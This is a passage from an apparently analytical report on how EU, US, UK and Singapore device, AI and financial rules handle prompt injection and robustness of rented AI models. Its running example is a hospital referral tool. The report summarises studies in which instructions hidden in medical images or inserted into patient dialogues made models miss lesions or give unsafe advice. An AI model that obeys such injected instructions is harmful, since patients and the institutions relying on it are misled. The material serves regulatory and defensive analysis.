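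Many medical and vehicle products can't use this route. Article 2 of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU regulations on medical devices, in vitro diagnostics and type-approval for motor vehicle safety. If the referral tool is a medical device, its maker can't rely on Article 42(3), but the maker might be able to if the tool is high-risk only because of Annex III. Credit-scoring software that a firm sells to banks could also qualify, but a system that a bank builds for itself and never puts on the market would not. For tools that customers use over the internet, the answer may depend on how the Cyber Resilience Act treats remote data processing, which the Commission's July 2026 guidance covers.

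Ordinary cybersecurity measures don't do much against adversarial examples. They keep intruders out, limit what each user can reach and repair faulty code. A letter with hidden instructions arrives through the normal channel from someone entitled to send it, and it doesn't rely on faulty code. Some ordinary measures still help. The hospital can verify who sent a letter, and the maker can limit repeated submissions and keep logs to detect an attack afterwards. CEN and CENELEC treat the two kinds of protection as separate. They leave conventional cybersecurity out of their draft's scope but expect makers to apply both.

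Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, a maker using the Cyber Resilience Act route should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when assessing the product's risks. But a recital only guides interpretation and sets no test. The route also covers only cybersecurity, so the maker must still show separately that the product copes with errors and faults.

### What notified bodies check

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before sale. Whether a notified body examines a product's resistance to attack depends on why the product is high-risk. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, makers of credit-scoring and most other Annex III systems assess their own products, a procedure called internal control. They do so even if no harmonised standard exists, so the same firm may choose the pass mark, run the tests and declare that the product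 has passed.

When a medical device needs outside assessment, the notified body that examines it also checks it against the AI Act's requirements. The law sets no numerical limit, so the notified body can ask the referral tool's maker why it considers 1% appropriate and refuse a certificate if the answer is poor. Notified bodies could end up setting working limits one product at a time, and two of them could reach different conclusions about similar tools. A cited standard would narrow those differences, though how much would depend on how firm its acceptance criteria were.

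### The referral tool's five parts

The table applies this to the five parts of a robustness requirement, assuming the referral tool is high-risk and the final cybersecurity standard resembles the draft.

| Part | Fixed by law | Added by the standard | Chosen by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Unauthorised third parties; a list of attack types | A method for identifying threats and stating what attackers know | Who might send malicious letters, and how many |
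| Measure | None for attacks | Types of test | For example, the share of attack letters that gain a place |
| Pass mark | "Appropriate" | Acceptance criteria, probably without a common number | The number |
| Evidence | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | What to test and document | How many attacks to run, and how strong |
| Answerable party | The provider, normally the maker | Nothing | Nothing; a contract can only share the cost |

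The maker could work out a pass mark from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it expects *n* attack letters a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the highest acceptable success rate per letter is:

rate = 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*)

The maker might assume five attack letters a year at a hospital that accepts letters only from known doctors, which makes the limit about 1%. If the hospital accepts letters from anyone, the maker might assume 100 a year, and the limit falls to about 0.05%.

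The pass mark determines how much testing the maker needs. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the maker would have to run about 290 test attacks in the first case and about 5,800 in the second, all of them unsuccessful. Those figures hold only if the test letters fairly represent what real attackers would send, which is the hardest part to establish.

The company itself chose the 5% in this calculation, which is its limit on how often other patients lose their place to a manipulated letter. Neither the Act nor the draft standard gives a figure for this, so a competitor could choose 20%, document its reasons and sell its tool to another hospital.

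## Medical devices and clinical software

If the referral tool is a medical device, a maker that chose 20% would have to defend the figure to a device regulator or a notified body. Under US and EU device law, the manufacturer is responsible for the whole device, including any software it bought. The manufacturer is the firm that sells the device under its own name, which is normally the product maker. This rule is much older than general AI models, and it works best when a manufacturer can learn enough about each purchased part to judge how dangerous a failure of that part would be.

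### Bought-in software

Device makers in both markets use IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software. Its category "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, covers existing software that wasn't developed for the device and older software without adequate development records. A general model fits the first description. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly says in its 2023 guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* that a manufacturer that buys software gives up control over the software's development but is still responsible for the device's safety.

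A manufacturer can use SOUP without seeing the source code, but the standard requires it to record each item's name, supplier and version. With a rented model, the version name may not identify the model that answers a request. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed flagged requests to an older model. Except for the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer must also write down what the item has to do for the device to work. The maker of the referral tool might want to require that the model never follow an instruction in a letter. No developer can promise that at present, so the maker would have to decide what failure rate it could tolerate and build its own safeguards for those failures.

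The manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could create a hazard. For an operating system, the list contains specific bugs, many of which have fixes. The nearest equivalent for a general model is a system card, which gives average attack success rates in settings that may differ greatly from a clinic. The manufacturer also needs a procedure for evaluating upgrades. With an ordinary software library, the manufacturer can decide when to install a new version, but the developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards around it at any time.

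IEC 62304 is better suited to prompt injection in one respect. When a manufacturer assigns its software to a safety class, it must assume that the software will fail. The class depends on how serious the harm could be after accounting for safeguards outside the software. It ranges from class A, where no unacceptable risk remains, to class C, where someone could die or be seriously injured. This is close to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to limit the damage an injected instruction can do. A referral tool that books appointments by itself could delay a cancer diagnosis, which points to class C. If a nurse reliably checked every change that delayed a patient's appointment, the manufacturer could argue for a lower class.

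### Experiments on medical models

Published clinical experiments can show manufacturers some of the ways a model fails. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models that read both images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The attacks were meant to make a model overlook a lesion, and some hid the instruction in the medical image, where a human observer would be unlikely to notice it. All four models were susceptible across 594 attacks, which required no access to the models' weights.

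If the model misses a lesion, a radiologist who compares its report with the scan may still find it. But a radiologist who uses the model to decide which scans to open first could reach that patient late and see no sign of why.

Lee, Jun and colleagues studied medical advice using 216 simulated dialogues between a patient and a model, covering 12 clinical scenarios. They attacked half of the dialogues by inserting text into the exchange and used the other half as controls. The attack succeeded in 94.4% of the attacked dialogues, including 33 of the 36 in the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy. In 69.4% of the attacked dialogues, the model still gave unsafe advice at a later turn.

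The models rarely gave the same bad advice in the control dialogues, so their medical knowledge evidently did not protect them from the attacks. The main experiment used small models, but the researchers also tested the leading models of late 2025, with far fewer attempts. Every attack on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, as did 80% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were too few attempts for the difference between 80% and 100% to mean much.

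Both studies attacked models without the filters, fixed fields or staff checks that a careful manufacturer would add, so their results are better evidence of the need for those safeguards than of how well finished devices would resist attack. Developers have also replaced all of these models. Anthropic's 2026 tests cover newer models, but only in coding, browsing and similar work. A manufacturer that wants a robustness figure for a current model in clinical use will probably have to measure it itself.

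### What the FDA asks for

The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. Five of its rules and documents are relevant to attacks, but only the first is binding law.

| Source | Status | What it covers on attacks | What it covers on the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | In force | "Reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity | List of software components |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Final; revised February 2026 | Threat model, risk assessment, testing | Risks from the supply chain |
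| AI lifecycle guidance | Draft since January 2025 | Poisoning, evasion, model theft | Description of the model and its development |
| Guidance on planned changes | Final; reissued August 2025 | Depends on the tests in the manufacturer's plan | Changes described in advance |
| Discussion paper on generative AI | Comments closed in October 2026 | Prompt injection, by name | Voluntary files from model developers |

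#### Cybersecurity before sale

Congress added section 524B to US device law in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A referral tool that sends letters to a model through an API would qualify if it counts as a medical device. Its manufacturer must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including bought-in ones. A reviewer would learn very little about prompt injection from seeing a general model named in that list.

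The current guidance on meeting these duties is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor revision to match new quality management rules. The guidance covers software in general, not AI specifically, but several of its recommendations have large consequences for a rented model.

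The FDA wants the threat model to cover the whole "medical device system", meaning the device and the systems it connects to. It gives hospital networks and update servers as examples, and an AI model on a developer's servers seems to belong with them. The FDA also wants manufacturers to include supply-chain risks and to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter its traffic. Such an attacker could add a hidden instruction to a scan on its way to the AI model, so a manufacturer could not dismiss the oncology attacks as unrealistic.

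The guidance also conflicts with deriving a pass mark from the number of malicious letters expected each year. The FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It asks manufacturers to assess exploitability (how easily someone could use a weakness) instead. Before sale, they should assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption. The success rate per letter is still useful evidence of exploitability, but the estimate of five or 100 attack letters a year would be much harder to defend.

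Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria and submit them to the FDA with the scoring method. There is no common threshold here either, but an FDA reviewer sees the manufacturer's threshold before the device goes on sale. Known vulnerabilities count as reasonably foreseeable risks, so a device maker can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable if the model developer's system card reports successful attacks.

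The FDA accepts the transfer of remaining risk from manufacturer to hospital only when the manufacturer knows, assesses and communicates all the relevant risk information, including risks inherited from the supply chain. A manufacturer that has neither seen nor produced attack results for its model would struggle to meet that condition. Inadequate security information in the labelling can also make a device "misbranded", which is a legal violation. For a cyber device, failing to maintain the required security processes is a prohibited act. These consequences fall on the manufacturer, even if the weakness is in the model.

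#### AI software and planned changes

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software also covers threats specific to AI. The National Law Review lists data poisoning, model theft, data leakage and "model evasion", which means crafting inputs to deceive a model. An instruction hidden in a referral letter would count as evasion. The draft asks manufacturers to describe the model and how it was developed, but a firm using another developer's model can describe these only as far as that developer's documents allow.

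The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the long-pending draft as a second-tier priority. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA's guidance on planned changes is already final. The agency first issued it in December 2024 and published the current version on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). It explains the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer update AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety.

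This works well when the manufacturer makes the changes itself, for example by retraining its model on new scans every year. The maker of the referral tool can't describe the next version of a rented model, because only the developer knows what will be in it. It could still describe how it will respond, for example by listing the prompt-injection tests each new version must pass, provided the developer lets it keep using the old version until the new one passes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also notes the tension between writing plans in advance and using systems whose changes are hard to specify.

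### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency but makes no rules, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025. MedTech Dive reports that the first meeting covered the whole life of devices that use generative AI and the second covered digital mental health. Commenters disagreed about whether the agency needed new rules. One group quoted in RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* argued that manufacturers must already show, before sale, how they control variable outputs.

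The FDA next released a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The central idea is to test a device somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard examinations followed by observation in practice. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as configured for real use rather than the general model alone, which is sensible because resistance to attack varies a lot with tools, filters and setting. It would expect more evidence for riskier devices, with risk depending on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output could be.

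*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, lists ten elements that the examination might cover. One is "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", which includes adversarial prompting, prompt injection and emotional manipulation. A device also fails this element if it refuses too much. Another element, robustness and reliability, covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions and the order of inputs. So the FDA would test how a device handles ordinary variation under "robustness" and how it handles attacks under "scope maintenance".

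Placing prompt injection under scope works when a user talks a diabetes assistant into giving legal advice, because the device has visibly left its task. But an attack on the referral tool can succeed while the tool stays within its task, since "urgent" is a permitted answer. A separate element on escalation is more relevant because it counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary alarms as errors, but a tester would have to add malicious letters to measure the effect of attacks.

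Manufacturers would set the tests, scoring and acceptance criteria in advance. Innolitics also reads the paper as open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices. For example, they could see that one referral tool had a 20% failure rate and a competitor's had 5%. But a shared list of attacks would become less useful as manufacturers tuned their products to it. The FDA also names contamination of training data as a problem with public benchmarks.

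#### Files from model developers

The paper contains one proposal aimed at firms that train general models. Such a firm could file confidential information with the FDA in a "master file", and a device maker could cite the file in its application with that firm's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including known limitations, failure modes, safeguards, test results relevant to health care and commitments about updates. The FDA already accepts master files for other device components.

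A master file would let a reviewer examine attack results that a developer won't give to its customers. The device maker might still have to design safeguards without seeing those results. Filing would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to show that its own device was safe. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges in the paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer with a good record might file to attract medical customers, but one with poor results could choose not to file.

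#### Monitoring after sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model and that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The firm sells this kind of work, but its argument is persuasive for a hosted model, which the developer can change without notice. Rerunning the same tests every night, as Innolitics has proposed since 2024, could reveal such a change. Katten, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, also expects that monitoring may have to include the underlying model.

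Monitoring is weaker against attacks that are rare and meant to look ordinary. In one method from the paper, independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. If they review a random 2% of referrals and five manipulated letters arrive in a year, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those letters is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The reviewer would still have to notice text that may be invisible. Monitoring can supplement attack tests before sale, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

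#### The response

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That position would leave open how a device maker and the developer of its model should divide the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing risk by independence and consequence, but wants the framework to exclude software that isn't legally a device. The Chamber's members include both device manufacturers and model developers.

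In August, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could be months or years away, because the main guidance came years after the FDA's first AI discussion paper in 2019. The agency has since planned to move faster, and Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until that guidance appears, a manufacturer that wants to know how many successful prompt injections the FDA will tolerate has to ask the agency about its own device.

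### Two laws for one device in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software with information security in mind and to protect it against unauthorised access. It does not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data, but the AI Act does. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance published in June 2025 by the EU's AI Board and committee of device authorities, treats the two laws as complementary. Manufacturers have to meet both, and can use one quality-management system and one set of technical documents to do so.

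The AI Act requires the referral tool to resist manipulative letters, and the device regulation provides a way to judge the harm they could cause. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain. It therefore has to explain to its notified body why faster sorting for most patients justifies some chance that a manipulated letter will delay others. This is a better basis for a pass mark than a figure the company picked alone, though neither law specifies how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

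The device's class determines whether a notified body is involved. The regulation has four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires a notified body, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The referral tool would probably be in IIa or IIb if its urgency rating counts as information for such decisions.

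The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices and reports "diverging practices across the EU" among them. They could also differ in the attack success rates they accept.

#### The December 2025 proposal

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to medical device law to simplify it and reduce costs, especially for small manufacturers. The proposal would strengthen coordination between notified bodies, which might make their views on attack testing more consistent. It would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already covers vehicles.

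Like carmakers, device makers would then have no direct duty under Article 15 and probably no right to a written agreement with the model's developer. Any matching requirements would have to come through device law. Emergency triage tools might still be directly covered because Annex III lists that use separately.

The European Commission says the proposal complements EU policy on AI because it pursues the same objectives, but shared objectives are not enough to protect the referral tool. The device regulation covers information security only in general terms, so a manufacturer and its notified body would have to work out for themselves that they need to test how the tool handles a poisoned patient record or an instruction in a scan.

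The December proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and it has not yet changed how the AI Act treats devices. The July 2026 amendment to the Act left devices in Section A and offered their makers narrower relief. The two approaches differ mainly in timing. According to the amendment's recitals, device law must already give equivalent protection before the Commission limits a duty, whereas the December proposal would remove the direct duty first.

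A manufacturer preparing for August 2028 should therefore plan for Article 15 to apply. Attack tests done for that purpose would still be useful if devices were later moved out of Article 15's scope, because any matching rules in device law would presumably require similar evidence.

### Clinical software that is not a device

Much of the AI that doctors use may never go through device review. Hall Render lists clinical documentation, care coordination, patient outreach and workflow support as uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority. A documentation assistant, or "scribe", listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. If it only records what people said, its maker can argue that it has no medical purpose. That argument is weaker if the assistant also suggests diagnoses.

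US law excludes software for a clinic's administrative support, including appointment scheduling, from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The referral tool does not clearly fit either exclusion. Its maker could call it scheduling software, but it ranks patients by medical urgency. The second exclusion also fits poorly, because the booking staff who act on the tool's ratings are not clinicians. Covington points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

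General chatbots usually fall outside medical device rules for a different reason. The EU definition of a device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and intended use is also central in the US. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims is normally not a device manufacturer, even if many people ask the chatbot about their medicines. The same model could therefore be regulated as part of a device in one product but not in another, even if it gives the same answer in both. The medical-advice experiments are thus most relevant to products that no device regulator reviews.

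Sources disagree on how many regulated devices use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. However, Innolitics, a consultancy, describes an FDA clearance in December 2025 for an UpDoc product with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The difference may be one of definition, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. With that design, an attacker who injects instructions might mislead the conversation but could not rewrite the protocol.

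Where device law does not apply, robustness requirements depend on other rules and on the buyer. In the EU, a documentation assistant sold as software may have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's general cybersecurity requirements. If a tool has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, Article 15 applies whether or not the tool is a device. In the US, developers' own policies and hospitals' purchasing conditions determine much of what is required. The law firm Hall Render advises hospitals to validate such tools locally, review their output and plan for incidents, but its advice is not binding, and a small clinic may not have anyone who can test for prompt injection.

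Hospitals that build their own tools raise a further problem because they are both maker and user. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator released a draft bill in October 2026 that would give the FDA new authority over AI.

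Errors in an unregulated tool can reach a regulated one. Transcription software in hospitals has already produced made-up text without an attack. Suppose a patient uploads a document containing a hidden instruction, and an unregulated documentation assistant follows it by adding "suspected cancer" to the notes. A regulated referral tool later retrieves those notes and moves the patient up the list. Under the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, manufacturers should consider a device's connections to electronic medical records, so the referral tool's maker would be expected to treat the notes as a possible route of attack, but the assistant's maker may have had no obligation to test for it.

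## Banks, insurers and their model suppliers

Financial regulators supervise the firm, whatever software it uses, while device regulators review products, so software that isn't a device can fall outside their review. A bank that rents a general model is still responsible for what the model does in its business. The US banking agencies said in 2023 guidance, which covers every kind of supplier, that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and lawfully.

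A bank often both builds the product and deploys it. Its own staff may write the system prompt, connect the customer records and then use the tool to assess loans. This makes it easy to tell who is responsible, but the bank has no more access to the model than any other customer. A small lender also has little leverage over a large developer. Financial regulators tell firms how to check the models they use, and in the EU and the UK they also supervise some large suppliers directly.

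### Model risk management

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It addressed the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The typical model was statistical, such as a credit scorecard, which calculates a score from facts about a borrower. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same basic steps. Each step is harder to carry out for a general model that the bank reaches only through an API.

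The bank starts with an inventory, which should hold enough information to understand each model's risks. For a scorecard, that means the formula, its version and its uses. For a rented model, the bank can record a version name, but the safeguards can still change under that name, and it doesn't always identify which model produced a response. The bank may also buy software for another purpose without knowing that it contains a general model.

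Validation comes next, usually before first use. It includes a review of the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. A bank without access to the weights or training data can't do much of this review. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, and for some models they consider it more practical to compare the model with others. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The bank can do this without seeing inside the model, but it is a poor way to find attacks. If hidden text in a payslip raises an applicant's recorded income, the borrower may default two years later, but the bank can't tell that default from any other, and if the borrower repays, the bank has no sign that anything went wrong.

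The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get changes made. A bank's reviewers can challenge its prompt, its filters and what it uses the model for. They can't make the developer retrain the model, so their main power is to refuse approval or restrict what the tool may do.

Monitoring continues after approval. The guidance lists changes that might make a model perform worse, such as new products, clients or market conditions. These are all changes outside the model, but a supplier can also change the model it hosts.

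The agencies ask banks to consider aggregate risk, including the risk that several models depend on the same data or methods and fail together. This older idea suits general models well. A bank that uses one general model to read loan applications, complaints and insurance claims faces this risk, because an injected instruction that works in one tool may work in the others.

### The US revision of 2026

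The model risk guidance that replaced SR 11-7 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance on 17 April, says these models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

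The agencies expect a bank to use its general risk management to determine controls for tools outside the guidance, including generative AI, and they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because a fixed framework could not keep up with it, not because governance is unnecessary. Another, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, stresses that bankers now have to settle the difficult questions themselves. Both can be right, since a US bank needs some protection against prompt injection but SR 26-2 won't help it choose a threat model, a measure or a pass mark.

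Validators may also have to examine a language model that the guidance excludes. Suppose a language model reads payslips and passes an income figure to a conventional scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard, and validators should assess the quality of its inputs. A careful validator would therefore have to ask how easily an applicant could manipulate the language model.

SR 11-7 called for vendors to provide test results and disclose their models' limitations. The 2026 text says banks should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, but it no longer specifies what the vendor should provide. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". A bank that voluntarily applies the same principles to a general model can no longer cite SR 11-7's disclosure expectation when it asks the developer for the results of attack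 tests.

In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) wrote that national approaches to model and AI risk were increasingly diverging. The UK and Singapore illustrate how far they have diverged.

### The UK and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, applies supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement took effect in May 2024 and does not cover insurers. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes a summary of a borrower can count as a model without any special rule for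 AI.

In SS1/23, the PRA expects a bank to confirm that a vendor's model has met the bank's own validation standards, and to validate its own use of that model. A bank can validate its own use through an API, but whether it can confirm that the model met its standards depends on what the developer discloses. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, which gives at least one person a strong reason to ask the developer for that information.

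The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) chose the widest scope. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027. Expectations on controls over the life of an AI system, which matter more for attack testing, start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

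In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines that named prompt injection and data poisoning as risks of generative AI, as Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reported. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* explains that relying on vendors, cloud services or open-source models would not reduce an institution's accountability, and that MAS expected institutions to have due diligence, contractual protections and contingency plans in place.

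ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, asked MAS for a narrower rule that would concentrate on AI an institution buys directly. It wanted a separate discussion of the AI that suppliers use while providing some other service. That second group is very large, since it could include a chatbot used by a law firm or a call centre. But a model can be attacked whichever kind of contract it came under. The final guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This seems closer to the draft than to ASIFMA's request.

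| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Singapore: 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion | Banks and similar firms with approved capital models | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Covered if it fits the definition of a model | Covered, including agents |
| A supplier's model | The bank should validate it, even without full access | The bank's own validation standards apply | The institution remains accountable |
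| Start | April 2026 | May 2024 | October 2027 and October 2028 |

MAS lets institutions decide how best to meet its expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a practical handbook on generative AI guardrails in March 2026 to which they can turn for help (it appears in Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*). MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

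US states regulate insurance, and many have adopted a 2023 template bulletin on AI from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. It calls for insurers to investigate third-party AI before using it and, where they can, to obtain the right to audit suppliers. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority issued an opinion on AI that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The opinion's topics include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

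### Contracts and attack tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It treats suppliers as a source of information and communications technology (ICT) risk, whether or not their product is a "model". RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that provides digital services, such as cloud computing, software or data analytics, can be a third-party provider under the act. Access to a general model through an API is almost certainly such a service.

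Article 28 keeps the financial firm fully responsible for its legal duties and makes it keep a register of its technology contracts. Article 30 then lists terms that the contracts must contain. If the service supports a "critical or important function", which lending is for most banks, the contract must include:

- precise performance targets
- notice of developments that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the agreed service levels
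- rights of access, inspection and audit
- the supplier's cooperation in attack-based tests
- an exit plan with a transition period

These rights are already in force, unlike the written agreement under Article 25 of the AI Act, and they don't depend on high-risk classification. Their weak point is that the duty to give notice is tied to service levels. If the only agreed service level is 99.9% API availability, a developer could weaken an injection filter without missing that target and might have no duty to tell the bank. The bank would have to negotiate a target for resistance to attack, or at least a separate duty to announce changes to safeguards.

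DORA requires most financial firms to test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. The authorities also select some firms, mostly large ones, for threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, usually without telling the staff who defend them. Afterwards the firm writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the authority confirms that the test followed the rules.

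That confirmation covers how the bank ran the test, not whether it withstood the attack. The test provides evidence, but DORA sets no pass mark. DORA also doesn't require anyone to try prompt injection, and a team paid to imitate a criminal gang may well find an easier way to steal money than hiding instructions for the model in a payslip. The yearly tests are better suited to prompt injection because the bank can choose tests for a particular tool.

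Several banks that share a supplier may pool a threat-led test if separate tests might harm the supplier's other customers. For a general model, pooling could save many banks from running the same attacks. The pooled test would cover only the model they share, so each bank would still have to test its own prompts, tools and filters.

### Which suppliers the authorities supervise directly

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. They published their first list of these suppliers on 18 November 2025, after collecting data from firms' contract registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and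 specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

The UK's regime for "critical third parties" came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury made its first designations only in July 2026. They cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A parliamentary committee had recommended in January 2026 designating both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

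Neither first list includes a company whose main business is developing general models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the listed companies belong to groups that develop models, and their cloud services also host models from other developers. A bank that rents a model through one of these services therefore uses a directly supervised supplier, although the model's developer may not be directly supervised.

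Specialist developers are absent from the list partly because of how the EU authorities identify critical suppliers. The authorities look at how much financial firms depend on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. When banks use a model through a cloud company, their contract is with the cloud company, and the developer may appear in the register only as a subcontractor, if at all. This could change, since the authorities must update the list every year and a supplier can volunteer for designation.

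Even designation might do little for resistance to prompt injection, because regulators built both regimes with interruptions in mind. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected many financial firms at once. A model can approve manipulated loan applications without any outage. The EU authorities can look beyond outages because DORA also covers data integrity, but they would have to decide that manipulated outputs belong in their reviews.

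They would also need the staff. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the European authorities would start the work with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each company on the list, though national authorities also contribute to the examination teams. Their duties include yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. Still, an authority could ask a developer for its attack results on behalf of the whole sector, and the developer would find it much harder to refuse an authority than a single bank.

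Designation does not move responsibility from financial firms to the supplier, as PayTechLaw notes for the EU and Thomas notes for the UK in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. UK firms keep every outsourcing and resilience duty they already had. A bank that tells its supervisor that its model runs on a designated cloud has only partly addressed the risk of outages, and has not shown that the model itself is robust.

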